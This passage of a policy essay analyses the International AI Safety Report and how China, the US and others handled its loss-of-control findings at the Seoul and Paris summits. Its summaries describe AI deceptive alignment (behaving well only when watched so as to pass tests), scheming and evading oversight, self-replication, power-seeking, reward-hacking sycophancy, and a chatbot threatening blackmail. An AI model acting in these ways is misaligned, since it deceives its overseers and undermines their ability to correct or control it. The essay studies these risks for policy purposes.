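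The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, founded in 1955, has avoided this problem. Governments can review its drafts but not approve them, and the General Assembly acknowledges the finished reports in resolutions. Velasco and colleagues credit the committee with shaping radiation safety standards around the world, so a scientific body can influence policy without line-by-line approval. Pouget and colleagues doubted that the model would suit AI, because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee stays away from economic benefits and safety standards. Those differences would make a resolution on AI harder to negotiate, but governments would be negotiating the resolution, not the report. If China and the United States both voted for a resolution accepting a specific finding on loss of control, each would have public evidence of the other's position without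 either having edited the finding.

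## The interim report and its recorded disagreements, May 2024

The British government published the interim report by Bengio and his team on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. It also issued the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The report took about six months, and 75 experts contributed, most of them members of the Expert Advisory Panel or senior advisers. They wrote in the executive summary that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and that the science of general-purpose AI was not yet settled.

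The most advanced systems at the time were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. Most experts agreed that such systems could, for example, write short programs and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science, but could not reliably avoid false statements or come up with entirely new complex ideas. The experts disagreed mainly about what future systems would do.

### The text on loss of control

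In section 4.2.3, Bengio described loss of control as a future scenario in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once it is clear that they are causing harm. An agent is a system that can act in the world on its own, plan ahead and pursue goals.

The word "meaningfully" leaves some cases open. A country whose courts and power grid depended on AI agents might be able to switch them off in principle but find the consequences unbearable. Bengio listed pressure to delegate decisions to AI among the causes of loss of control, which suggests he would count this as loss of control, though he did not say so.

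Bengio traced the worry that people could lose control of AI to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. He thought it had become more prominent partly because some researchers had come to expect highly capable agents sooner. The agents of 2024 had very limited abilities, and experts broadly agreed that no known system posed a significant risk of loss of control.

One argument for concern is that developers train AI by rewarding it for scoring well on some measure, and it can score well in ways they did not intend. Bengio's example was chatbots that shift their stated opinions towards the user's, whether or not the user is right, because agreement gets better feedback. More capable systems can find more shortcuts like this. They might also competently pursue an unwanted goal in situations unlike their training, though Bengio noted that this was still a hypothesis. But some newer and more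 capable systems had been easier to control, because developers had better tools for training and overseeing them. Bengio concluded that it was unclear whether AI would become more or less controllable as it advanced.

Another argument comes from mathematical models of idealised agents that plan well and have a fixed goal. In many of these models, the agent does better if it gathers resources, interferes with oversight and avoids being switched off, much like the coffee-fetching machine in the first section. Bengio was cautious about applying this to real systems. Most of the research assumes that the agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over what a real system learns to pursue. Philosophers have also argued that a random goal does not imply all of these behaviours. Evidence from more realistic settings was weak, consisting of one mathematical result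 and some early experiments. However, Bengio also cited case studies in which AI systems had learned, without being prompted, to create false beliefs in others because this helped them achieve a goal.

People could also hand control to AI themselves. Companies might automate decisions under economic pressure even when the consequences are bad, and heavy reliance on an agent makes it harder to oversee. Bengio mentioned government, military and judicial decisions as particular concerns. Some people had stated an interest in building uncontrolled agents.

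Bengio named four abilities that would make all of this more dangerous: finding and exploiting software flaws, persuading people, automating AI research, and replicating and adapting without human help. All four were limited in May 2024, and some researchers argued that the field had made little progress towards the kind of AI that worried their colleagues. But several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, although it did not explicitly mention loss of control.

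Expert opinion on loss of control ranged from implausible to likely, and Bengio judged that the likelihood of extreme control failures "remains highly contentious". Experts had no agreed method for estimating it. He warned twice in the section that expert opinion could not replace research.

Bengio gave no probability of losing control and did not say how many experts held each view. In the first section's payoff example, a government's best choice depended on whether that probability was above or below one in ten, so section 4.2.3 would not have helped it decide. He did give governments a reason to start work before they knew how large the risk was. Reducing a large risk could require fundamental progress in safety research, and it was unclear whether that would take many years.

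### Why an irreversible loss of control might not be a catastrophe

Bengio distinguished the harm from a loss of control from whether people could reverse it. He illustrated the difference with computer viruses, which nobody has managed to eradicate but which have not brought down the internet. For an irreversible loss of control to become a catastrophe, the escaped system would also need the ability to do large-scale damage and would have to use it against people, for example because they were obstacles to its goal. Researchers had described such scenarios, but Bengio stressed that they remained hypothetical.

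The comparison with computer viruses shows that a permanent loss of control need not be severe, but it is less useful for judging how severe one would be. An ordinary virus follows its author's instructions, and defenders can study a copy and learn to block it. The AI agents that worry researchers could plan, so they might find ways around each new defence.

A government's choice depends on how bad losing control would be as well as how likely it is. In the payoff example, racing alone was worth 3, less than the 4 from mutual restraint, because it carried a one-in-five chance of an outcome worth −5. If an escaped system would instead be a lasting nuisance, like a virus, and leave the government with 1, racing alone would be worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1, or 4.2, and the government would prefer it to mutual restraint. Two governments that agreed on the probability of losing control could therefore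 make opposite choices because they disagreed about the consequences.

### Where the disagreements came from

Bengio thought that experts often disagreed about risks because they had different expectations about how quickly AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those measures would work.

Experts had the same data on past progress but interpreted it differently. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year, training data 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency 1.5- to 3-fold. If these trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the computing power used for the largest models published in 2023, and would use it 3 to 20 times more efficiently. Together, these gains would be equivalent to 120 to 2,000 times as much computing power. Shortages of data, chips, money or electricity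 could slow this growth.

Some researchers expected that much more computing power, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could produce systems that match people at most cognitive tasks. Others thought that current methods lacked essential parts of intelligence, such as common sense and an understanding of cause and effect, which more computing power would not supply. As an example of such failures, Bengio said that a model might learn from its training data that Olaf Scholz was Germany's ninth chancellor, yet fail to answer when asked who the ninth chancellor was. Progress could take many years if it depended on a conceptual breakthrough.

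GPT-4 seemed to score 42.5% on a set of mathematics problems called MATH, and researchers later used better methods to raise this to 84.3%, close to the score of expert humans. These results did not settle the argument, because developers had sometimes accidentally trained models on the answers to such tests, so a high score could partly reflect memory. Bengio thought the optimists and the sceptics could both be partly right, because AI systems still reasoned less well than most people but were improving with each generation.

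It helps to know the reasons behind an expert's estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Three experts each estimate the chance that highly capable agents will arrive within ten years, and the chance that people will then fail to control them.

| Expert | Capable agents arrive | Control fails if they arrive | Overall chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about both | 80% | 40% | 32% |
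| Trusts the safeguards | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Doubts the progress | 10% | 40% | 4% |

The expert who trusts the safeguards and the expert who doubts the progress both say 4%. If highly capable agents arrive, the expert who doubted the progress should raise that estimate to 40%, while the one who trusts the safeguards should raise it only to 5%. A government that had heard only the 4% figure would not know whether a breakthrough should change its plans.

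Bengio examined the technical side of these disagreements much more closely than the political side. He devoted a section to the pace of progress and a chapter to technical safeguards, but did not discuss policy interventions or how regulation might affect the speed of development. The ban on recommending policies partly explains this, though he could have described the options without recommending any. The omission mattered to rival governments because experts' estimates depended partly on what those governments would do.

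In his conclusion, Bengio came close to making a recommendation. He wrote that the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks. In the introduction, however, he had left policymakers to judge how cautious to be about risks that were still ambiguous.

### The Chair's note and Ireland's dissent

In a two-page note at the end, Bengio set out what he wanted to improve in the full report. He wanted broader coverage of the literature, more explicit judgements of how convincing particular studies were, and more on the environment and the "AI divide", meaning unequal access to AI's benefits around the world. He invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence. He did not mention any objection from the panel.

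The objections appear on the following page, under the heading "Differing views". Both came from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. He thought the general tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged the report's statement that the future of AI was not predetermined, but worried that the language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did and so weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

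Seoighe also asked for future editions to assess generative AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the information people receive, and to include the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He wanted them to cover human rights assessments done before AI systems go into use, and called their omission significant.

Bengio printed no reply to either objection. He wrote in the Chair's note that balance had been especially important to him, but he did not connect this with Seoighe's complaint. He came a little closer to an answer in a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which described the report as a study of the impact AI could have if governments and society failed to deepen their collaboration on safety. The bleak passages are less fatalistic than Seoighe feared if they are read as conditional in this way,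 but Bengio did not offer this as a response to him.

The request about human rights had more effect. Seoighe told Silicon Republic in *The stakes are high* (2025) that the UK team had addressed the objection in later versions. He described his role as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, so the objections under his name may have been partly theirs. One of those experts, the AI ethicist Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, joined the core writing group. Seoighe also said in the interview that the report was meant to consider what could go wrong, which suggests that he had become more comfortable with its focus on risk.

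Neither of his objections was about the likelihood of loss of control, and neither the Chinese nor the American nominee recorded any objection. That does not show that the two nominees agreed about the risk. Bengio wrote that "some experts" believed one thing and others believed another, which a panel member could accept whether they feared the risk or dismissed it. This wording made it easier for nominees from rival countries to accept the same text, so their acceptance revealed little about their own views.

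### What governments said in Seoul

Computer Weekly covered the disagreements in an article headlined *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* quoted Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who called the report "timely and authoritative". Yao was one of Bengio's senior advisers, so his opinion was not independent, and he did not speak for the Chinese government.

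Two ministers wrote forewords. Donelan, for Britain, emphasised the gaps in current knowledge. Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, included "autonomous systems exceeding human control" among the concerns about AI. No minister mentioned this concern in the forewords to later editions.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May. It had lower attendance and somewhat less news coverage than Bletchley, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The leaders met online on the first day, and the ministers met in Seoul on the second. CSIS noted that China was invited only to the ministers' meeting.

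Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU took part in the leaders' agreements. They mentioned Bengio's report in an annex, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), but not in the main text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). In the annex, they said they intended to draw on shared scientific assessments, "such as the International AI Safety Report", when setting and aligning their policies, "where appropriate".

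This was the strongest statement about the report by any group of governments in Seoul, and the group included the United States. At Bletchley, governments had agreed only to support the report's development, but in Seoul the leaders expressed an intention to use it, which is closer to the highest level of commitment described in the first section. The promise was still weak, because "where appropriate" lets each government decide when to follow it and "such as" lets them use a different assessment. The leaders also had not endorsed any particular finding.

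The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a separate text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in which they "note the publication" of the interim report. Diplomats use "note" to acknowledge something without approving it. The ministers used a warmer word, "commend", for the two host governments in the preceding paragraph. They also resolved to work together on future evidence-based reports on AI risk. For the governments that signed, this is a firmer basis for the later editions than the Bletchley agreement, which referred to a single report.

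| Text | Signatories | What they said about the report | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | 10 countries and the EU | Nothing | Did not sign |
| Statement of Intent, 21 May | The same | They intend to use such assessments to guide and align policies | Did not sign |
| Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | They note its publication and will work on future reports | Took part in the meeting but did not sign |

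The ministers were more specific about control than governments had been at Bletchley. They wrote of severe risks from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", rather than "issues of control", and gave examples such as deception, getting around safeguards, and copying itself and adapting without human approval. They also accepted the need to prevent misalignment in highly capable agents, and planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in France.

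Several of these examples resemble the dangerous capabilities that the interim report lists in section 4.2.3, but the ministers may not have taken them from it. The report had been public for only five days, and the ministers did not cite it as a reason for the passage. Their officials could have read the same research or received advice from the new AI safety institutes.

China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and that China joined the day's discussions on AI safety. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent both reported that China did not join the agreement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation*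 (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists nineteen governments as the main participants, and China is the only one of them that did not adopt the statement.

India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed, so the split was not simply between the West and everyone else. Of the 30 countries with a nominee on Bengio's panel, only Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign. Ireland's absence was probably unrelated to Seoighe's objections, since the Irish government is not on Japan's list of main participants.

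None of these accounts explains China's decision. The sentence about the interim report seems an unlikely obstacle, because noting a publication commits a government to almost nothing and China already had a nominee on the panel. The ministers also planned for common risk thresholds and cooperation among AI safety institutes, and wrote about human rights and fundamental freedoms. China may have objected to any of these or to the passage on human oversight, or the hosts may have given it little say in the drafting. An American official could not have learned Beijing's view of loss of control from its missing signature.

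## The first full report and the Paris summit, January to February 2025

The British government published the first full report on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. In the UK government's announcement, Bengio called the report "a common basis for policymakers around the world". Donald Trump had returned to office nine days before publication, and his new administration had taken no part in the agreements at Bletchley and Seoul.

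### What changed after the interim report

Since May 2024, new AI systems had matched experts in some tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and many companies were investing in agents. Bengio also made projections further ahead than in the interim report. If trends continued, developers would train some models with roughly 100 times the computing power of the largest models of 2023 by the end of 2026, and with 10,000 times as much by 2030. The 2026 figure was at the top of the interim report's range.

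He added a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled afterwards. For each risk, he now listed the gaps in the evidence and the difficulties for policymakers. He ended the key findings by warning that uncertainty about AI can make people fatalistic, even though their choices will determine its future. Ireland's nominee had raised a concern about fatalism in the interim report.

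Official sources differ on the number of contributors. Bengio gives 96, while the British web page for the report and the press release give 100. The list of names has 96: one Chair, 33 panel members, a scientific lead, a lead writer, 28 other writers and 32 senior advisers. The figure of 100 is probably rounded. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated only the 33 panel members, none of whom was a writer. Bengio's research institute, Mila, wrongly described all 96 as their nominees in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025).

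### A new definition of loss of control

In the interim report, Bengio had described a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm. The 2025 definition (given in the first section) leaves out the harm and requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. It would therefore cover a system that copied itself beyond anyone's reach and then did nothing, but not a destructive system that its operators knew how to shut down within a day.

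In section 2.2.3, the International AI Safety Report also distinguished passive from active loss of control. Loss of control is passive when people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for them to oversee, or when they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Psychologists have recorded many cases of people complacently following a machine's recommendations. Loss of control is active when the systems undermine it, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. This behavior may be designed or unintended.

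Researchers have mostly studied active, unintended loss of control, and Bengio followed the literature by devoting the rest of the section to active scenarios. This left little space for passive loss of control, the kind that a race between governments could produce most directly. Bengio noted that, to keep up, a competitor may delegate more to AI than it would otherwise choose to.

### The abilities a system would need

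An active loss of control requires an AI system that can undermine human control and uses that ability. Bengio listed ten "control-undermining capabilities" that researchers had proposed. Five concern carrying out tasks: following long plans with many tools, attacking computer systems, copying itself and adapting, conducting research, and building better AI. The other five concern people and oversight: persuading people, creating false beliefs, inferring what others think, using information about its own situation, and finding ways to evade oversight, which researchers call scheming. These terms describe behaviour, and Bengio cautioned that they do not imply sentience.

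Nobody knew which combination of these abilities would be enough. That depends partly on a system's surroundings. A system with access to critical infrastructure would need less skill than one without it, and better safeguards would raise the skill required.

Much of the new evidence came from o1, OpenAI's newest family of models. Before releasing o1, OpenAI tested it for all ten abilities or commissioned others to do so, and the testers found rudimentary versions of several. One outside organisation reported that o1 had the "basic capabilities needed" for simple scheming. Studies of other recent systems also suggested that these abilities were growing.

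Bengio called the change since May 2024 a "modest advancement". That judgement is hard to check because many of the abilities had no widely accepted test and researchers disagreed about how to interpret some results. He also warned that companies' economic incentives may bias the evidence they collect about their own systems, which is a reason for caution about o1.

There was much more agreement about existing systems. In the executive summary, Bengio reported a broad consensus that these systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In section 2.2.3, he made the narrower claim that they posed no meaningful risk of *active* loss of control. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the tests looked for abilities such as scheming, and people could become dependent on a system without them.

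Bengio's forecast for the next several years depended on how fast AI advanced. He considered it unlikely that any system would become capable enough to escape control unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case he could not rule it out. He thought the evidence was compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress.

### Whether a system would use them

A person might deliberately give up control to an AI system. Bengio quoted a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. Others might do it to cause harm or to protect a system from outside interference. Without adequate safeguards, one motivated person with a sufficiently capable system could be enough to cause a loss of control. But there was little evidence about how many people would want to do this, and researchers had done little work on preventing it.

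Most of the concern is about misalignment. An early version of one leading chatbot told a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Nobody had intended it to talk this way. Such failures are easy to notice, so developers can at least try to correct them. Researchers worry more about deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned system initially appears to behave well.

Bengio explained how this could arise by comparing an AI system to a dog. If its owner scolds it for jumping on the sofa, the dog may learn to stay off the sofa only when the owner is at home. A system that could tell when people were observing it might likewise learn to behave well only then, and it would pass safety tests. Researchers had mostly studied deceptive alignment in artificial settings. One study found that standard safety techniques could not easily detect and remove it once present, but the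 evidence did not show how likely it was to arise in practice.

Evidence was still mixed on whether misalignment would become easier or harder to prevent. As AI takes on more difficult tasks, people find it harder to judge the results. But human feedback had greatly reduced some problems, such as offensive outputs, and AI tools could already help people give feedback faster or more accurately. More varied training examples also tend to make systems generalise better.

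The mathematical arguments about power-seeking, described in the previous section, did not settle the question either. Bengio also cautioned that they rely on the concept of an AI system's "goals", and researchers can't yet observe goals directly or say exactly what they are in a general-purpose model.

There was therefore less evidence about how AI systems would use their abilities than about what those abilities were. Experts who agreed on all of o1's test results could still disagree about whether a more capable successor would ever turn against its operators.

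### Three camps without numbers

Bengio sorted experts into three camps by whether they thought loss of control was implausible, likely, or modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. As in the interim report, he did not say how many experts were in each camp or what probability "likely" or "modest" stood for.

The period also varies. In the executive summary, the three opinions on loss of control are about the next several years, but the box at the start of section 2.2.3 gives no period. An expert who thought loss of control implausible by 2030 but likely by 2060 could therefore belong to two camps.

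Numerical estimates would have helped the government in the first section's payoff example, whose choice depended on whether the chance of losing control was above 10%. "Implausible" presumably means less than that, and "likely" means more. But "modest" might mean 5% or 20%, so the middle opinion could support either choice.

One objection is that each government can cite the experts who support its existing policy. A government that wants to race can quote those who find loss of control implausible, while its rival quotes those who find it likely, and both will be quoting the report accurately. This is easier because the report doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view. For illustration, experts who call loss of control implausible might mean a 1% chance, those who call the risk modest might mean 10%, and those who call it likely might mean 60%.

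| Share who say implausible | Share who say modest | Share who say likely | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 16.4% |

These invented averages fall on opposite sides of the one-in-ten line, yet Bengio's description would be accurate in both cases.

The best reply is that the experts disagreed. A single estimate would have misreported their views, and those who rejected it would have said so in public. Any government that disliked the estimate could then have quoted them. The founding rules also required Bengio to describe disagreements. These are good reasons not to force a consensus, but he could have published numbers without one. He could have asked all 96 contributors for the probability of losing control by a given year and printed the full range of answers, which none of them would have had to disown.

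The contributors were not a random sample, so a poll of them would partly have reflected whom Bengio and the governments had chosen, and a precise figure can look more solid than the evidence behind it. Still, readers would have learned whether the experts who called the risk implausible were a handful or a majority.

A government that claimed to accept the text still could not say that existing systems could already escape control, that the relevant abilities had stopped growing, or that experts had ruled out the risk. If it sided with the experts who found loss of control implausible, it should have been able to say whether that was because it expected slow progress or because it expected capable systems to behave well. Its rival could question that reason as new evidence came in, so the text gave the two governments something specific to argue about even though it did not establish how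 large the risk was.

### The evidence dilemma and the note on o3

Bengio used the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem governments face when AI changes quickly. Measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or unable to prevent the harm. His example of a risk that arrived suddenly was student cheating, which went from negligible to widespread within a year because of AI.

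Waiting is safe only if clear evidence arrives early enough. If safeguards take four years to develop and researchers can prove the danger only one year before it becomes serious, a government that waits for proof will have its safeguards three years late. Extremely rapid progress would shorten the warning, and so would deceptive alignment, because a dangerous system would look safe. Bengio wrote that if both happened, waiting until the risk was clear might not leave enough time. He also told policymakers to consider the cost of preparation and the possibility that the risk never appears.

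He said that companies and governments were developing schemes that might ease the dilemma. Under some of them, new evidence of a risk triggers specific safeguards, while others require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Triggers could appeal to rival governments that disagree about loss of control. A government that thinks loss of control is implausible expects the safeguards never to be triggered, so it should have little objection to promising them, while one that thinks it likely would value that promise highly.

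A trigger works only if both sides trust the test behind it. The International AI Safety Report found that existing tests were mostly spot checks, which often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. According to the report, special features in computer chips might one day help countries verify each other's compliance with an agreement, but reliable ones did not yet exist.

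AI advanced again before the report came out, so Bengio added his late note on OpenAI's o3. The model did much better than any earlier one on some of the field's hardest tests, and on some of them it outperformed many human experts. Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach.

Inference scaling, in which a trained model uses more computing power on each problem, appeared to explain part of the improvement. The method is expensive, but the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, showed that researchers were bringing the cost down.

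Bengio concluded that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and he named loss of control among the risks that o3's results could affect. The note is relevant to his conditional forecast that if progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out loss of control within several years, but he did not revise that forecast. OpenAI had published test results but nothing about o3's real-world performance, so there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. Governments reading the report in January 2025 encountered the evidence dilemma in its opening pages.

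### How the summit treated the report

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February. Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain had written in their foreword that the report "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the summit. In the British press release, Chappaz praised the work of Bengio's team and said that it should continue for the long term.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussion of the report was "relegated to a back room". Other organisations hurriedly arranged talks in hotels around the city on emerging security threats and companies' safety plans, and the opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh was disappointed, having hoped that Paris would continue the work begun at Bletchley, but other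 accounts support his. A summary from AI for Good, a UN platform, called the report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's approach to safety. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported that speakers urged faster progress, including Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

*What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British trade body techUK, lists the report's publication among the summit's results. That gives the summit too much credit, since the report came out before the summit began and the governments' final statement doesn't mention it.

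### The statement and its signatories

The final text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is mostly about access to AI, innovation, jobs and energy. The signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in cooperation on AI safety and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", but did not mention loss of control, misalignment or catastrophic harm. They reaffirmed their commitment to set up a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations but passed over the International AI Safety Report, which had been published two weeks earlier.

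The hosts may not have wanted the statement to mention the report or loss of control, since France had renamed the summit and shifted its focus towards investment. The Council of the European Union (2025) had sent delegations a draft dated 7 February, three days before the summit began. That draft already mentioned neither subject, and the passage on safety did not change afterwards. According to RUSI's account, The Times reported that Washington had insisted on a statement with no reference to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. But the final statement mentions the environment and the United Nations several times, so if Washington made those demands, the hosts ignored two of the three.

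Reports of the number of signatories differ because the French presidency issued a confused first list. It had 73 entries, counting Estonia twice and mixing countries with organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. It includes China but not the United States or Britain. Of the 30 countries with a nominee on Bengio's panel, 24 signed. Besides the United States and Britain, the missing countries were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, though a missing name does not prove that a government refused.

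Britain had commissioned the report, yet it refused to sign the summit statement, partly over security. Officials complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. In TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*, the prime minister's spokesperson said more vaguely that Britain would sign only what it judged to be in its national interest. Kyle, a British minister, had warned elsewhere that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", but he did not attribute this view to Bengio's findings.

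### Vice President Vance's speech

On the second day, JD Vance told the other leaders, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He had come to talk about "AI opportunity". His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers. None of them concerned Bengio's report or loss of control. He also said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as The Journal reported.

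Vance did not dispute any finding on loss of control. On the evidence dilemma, he emphasised the danger of acting too early, which he thought could paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. That danger is real, and Bengio had also told policymakers to consider it, but Vance did not weigh it against the danger of acting too late in his main points. He made a bolder claim about employment, saying that AI "will never replace human beings". Bengio had reported that economists disagreed about whether new jobs would make up for the ones that AI eliminated, and no expert evidence in the report supports Vance's claim.

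Vance left some room for cooperation, saying that America wanted partners and that the world needed international rules that would encourage AI instead of strangling it. He clearly did not count China among those partners. Without naming it, he warned that partnership with "authoritarian regimes" meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". At Bletchley, Raimondo had defended competition with China but also called for joint solutions to global problems. Leila Fadel of the American broadcaster NPR, introducing Shivaram's *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (2025), said that a summit first conceived to discuss AI safety was becoming less and less about safety.

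### China's position and the levels each rival reached

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was among the leaders present, according to Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*. He outranked Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had spoken at Bletchley. Chinese experts in Paris called for cooperation on reducing AI risks, according to RUSI, but they were not speaking for their government. A former Chinese ambassador to Britain responded to the report by suggesting "TL:DR", internet slang for "too long; didn't read", according to AI for Good's summary. Britain added a Chinese translation of the executive summary to its web page on 18 February, a week after the summit ended.

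China's signature on the Paris statement is easy to explain without reference to loss of control. At Bletchley, its delegation had asked for developing countries to have more say and for an international mechanism open to all. The Paris signatories supported capacity-building in developing countries and a panel at the United Nations. China had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which discussed AI systems that evade human oversight. It may have objected to that passage, but the two statements also differed in many other ways.

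| Government | Nominee named in the report | Minister publicly welcomed the report | Signed the Paris statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yi Zeng | No known statement | Yes |
| United States | Saif Khan | No known statement | No |
| Britain | Chris Johnson | Yes | No |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Yes | Yes |

By the end of the summit, both rivals had therefore done little more than name advisers to the report. China had also supported the report's production. It signed the Paris statement, but the statement doesn't mention the report, so signing it did not endorse the report. The United States had also supported production and named an adviser, and under President Biden it had gone slightly further in Seoul by declaring that it intended to use such assessments. The new administration had not repeated that intention. Neither government had publicly given one of the January findings as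 its reason for a decision, although two weeks was hardly long enough to expect that.

Washington learned nothing about China's view of loss of control from its signature in Paris, but Beijing could learn something from Vance's speech. Suppose Beijing had thought there was a 50% chance that Washington took the risk seriously. Suppose also that a government that did would have given such a speech with probability 0.1, and one that did not, with probability 0.5. Beijing should then have lowered its estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. Vance was also addressing European regulators and American companies, so even a worried government might have chosen those words. If the probability that it would was 0.3 instead of 0.1, the estimate would be about 38%, still well below the two-thirds that restraint required in the first section's example.

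## What governments did with the findings during 2025

Governments had the full report for two weeks before the Paris summit closed. Over the following months, China, the United States and the European Union issued important documents on AI. Ministries and regulators wrote most of these to guide their own work, so the documents are better evidence of whether officials used the report's findings than a summit statement is.

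Officials could cite the report, reach the same view without citing it, or leave out loss of control. Only a citation, or something close to one such as an unusual phrase from the report, is evidence that the report influenced them. Agreement alone is not, because officials could have reached the same view from the research Bengio summarised. A government that agrees with him still reveals something about its beliefs, which matters to a rival deciding whether to race.

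A government may have used the report without citing it. Strategies and frameworks often have few references, and an official might hear of a finding from the country's panel nominee without recording the source. Dates and distinctive wording can help identify such cases.

Five documents matter most for the claim that rivals share a baseline.

| Document | Reference to the report | Loss of control |
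|---|---|---|
| Mission of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, United States, June 2025 | Apparently none | Not among the risks listed |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, EU, July 2025 | None in its definition of loss of control | Companies that sign must assess it |
| AI Action Plan, United States, July 2025 | Apparently none | Not named, but the plan supports research on controlling AI |
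| Global AI Governance Action Plan, China, July 2025 | Apparently none | Not singled out |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, China, September 2025 | None known | Named, with countermeasures |

### China's framework

On 15 September 2025, TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. The framework, which is not binding, lists risks from AI and recommends measures against them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that leading Chinese laboratories, universities and companies took part, including Alibaba and Huawei.

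The drafters described loss of control more vividly than any government had at Bletchley or Seoul. They wrote that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". Jiang (2025) gives this translation in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state-run China Daily. The drafters proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages.

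Chinese experts close to the government considered this an important change. In a commentary, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the framework a "major leap" and said its purpose was to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy. Neither man was announcing a government position, but the regulator published Wang's commentary on its own website.

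The dates suggest that most of this did not come from Bengio's report. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that version 1.0 had already included AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. Version 1.0 came out in September 2024, more than four months before the full report. Its drafters could have read the interim report, which had a Chinese summary and came out almost four months before version 1.0. But a day before Britain announced that it had commissioned the report, Wu Zhaohui had told the Bletchley summit that humans must control AI.

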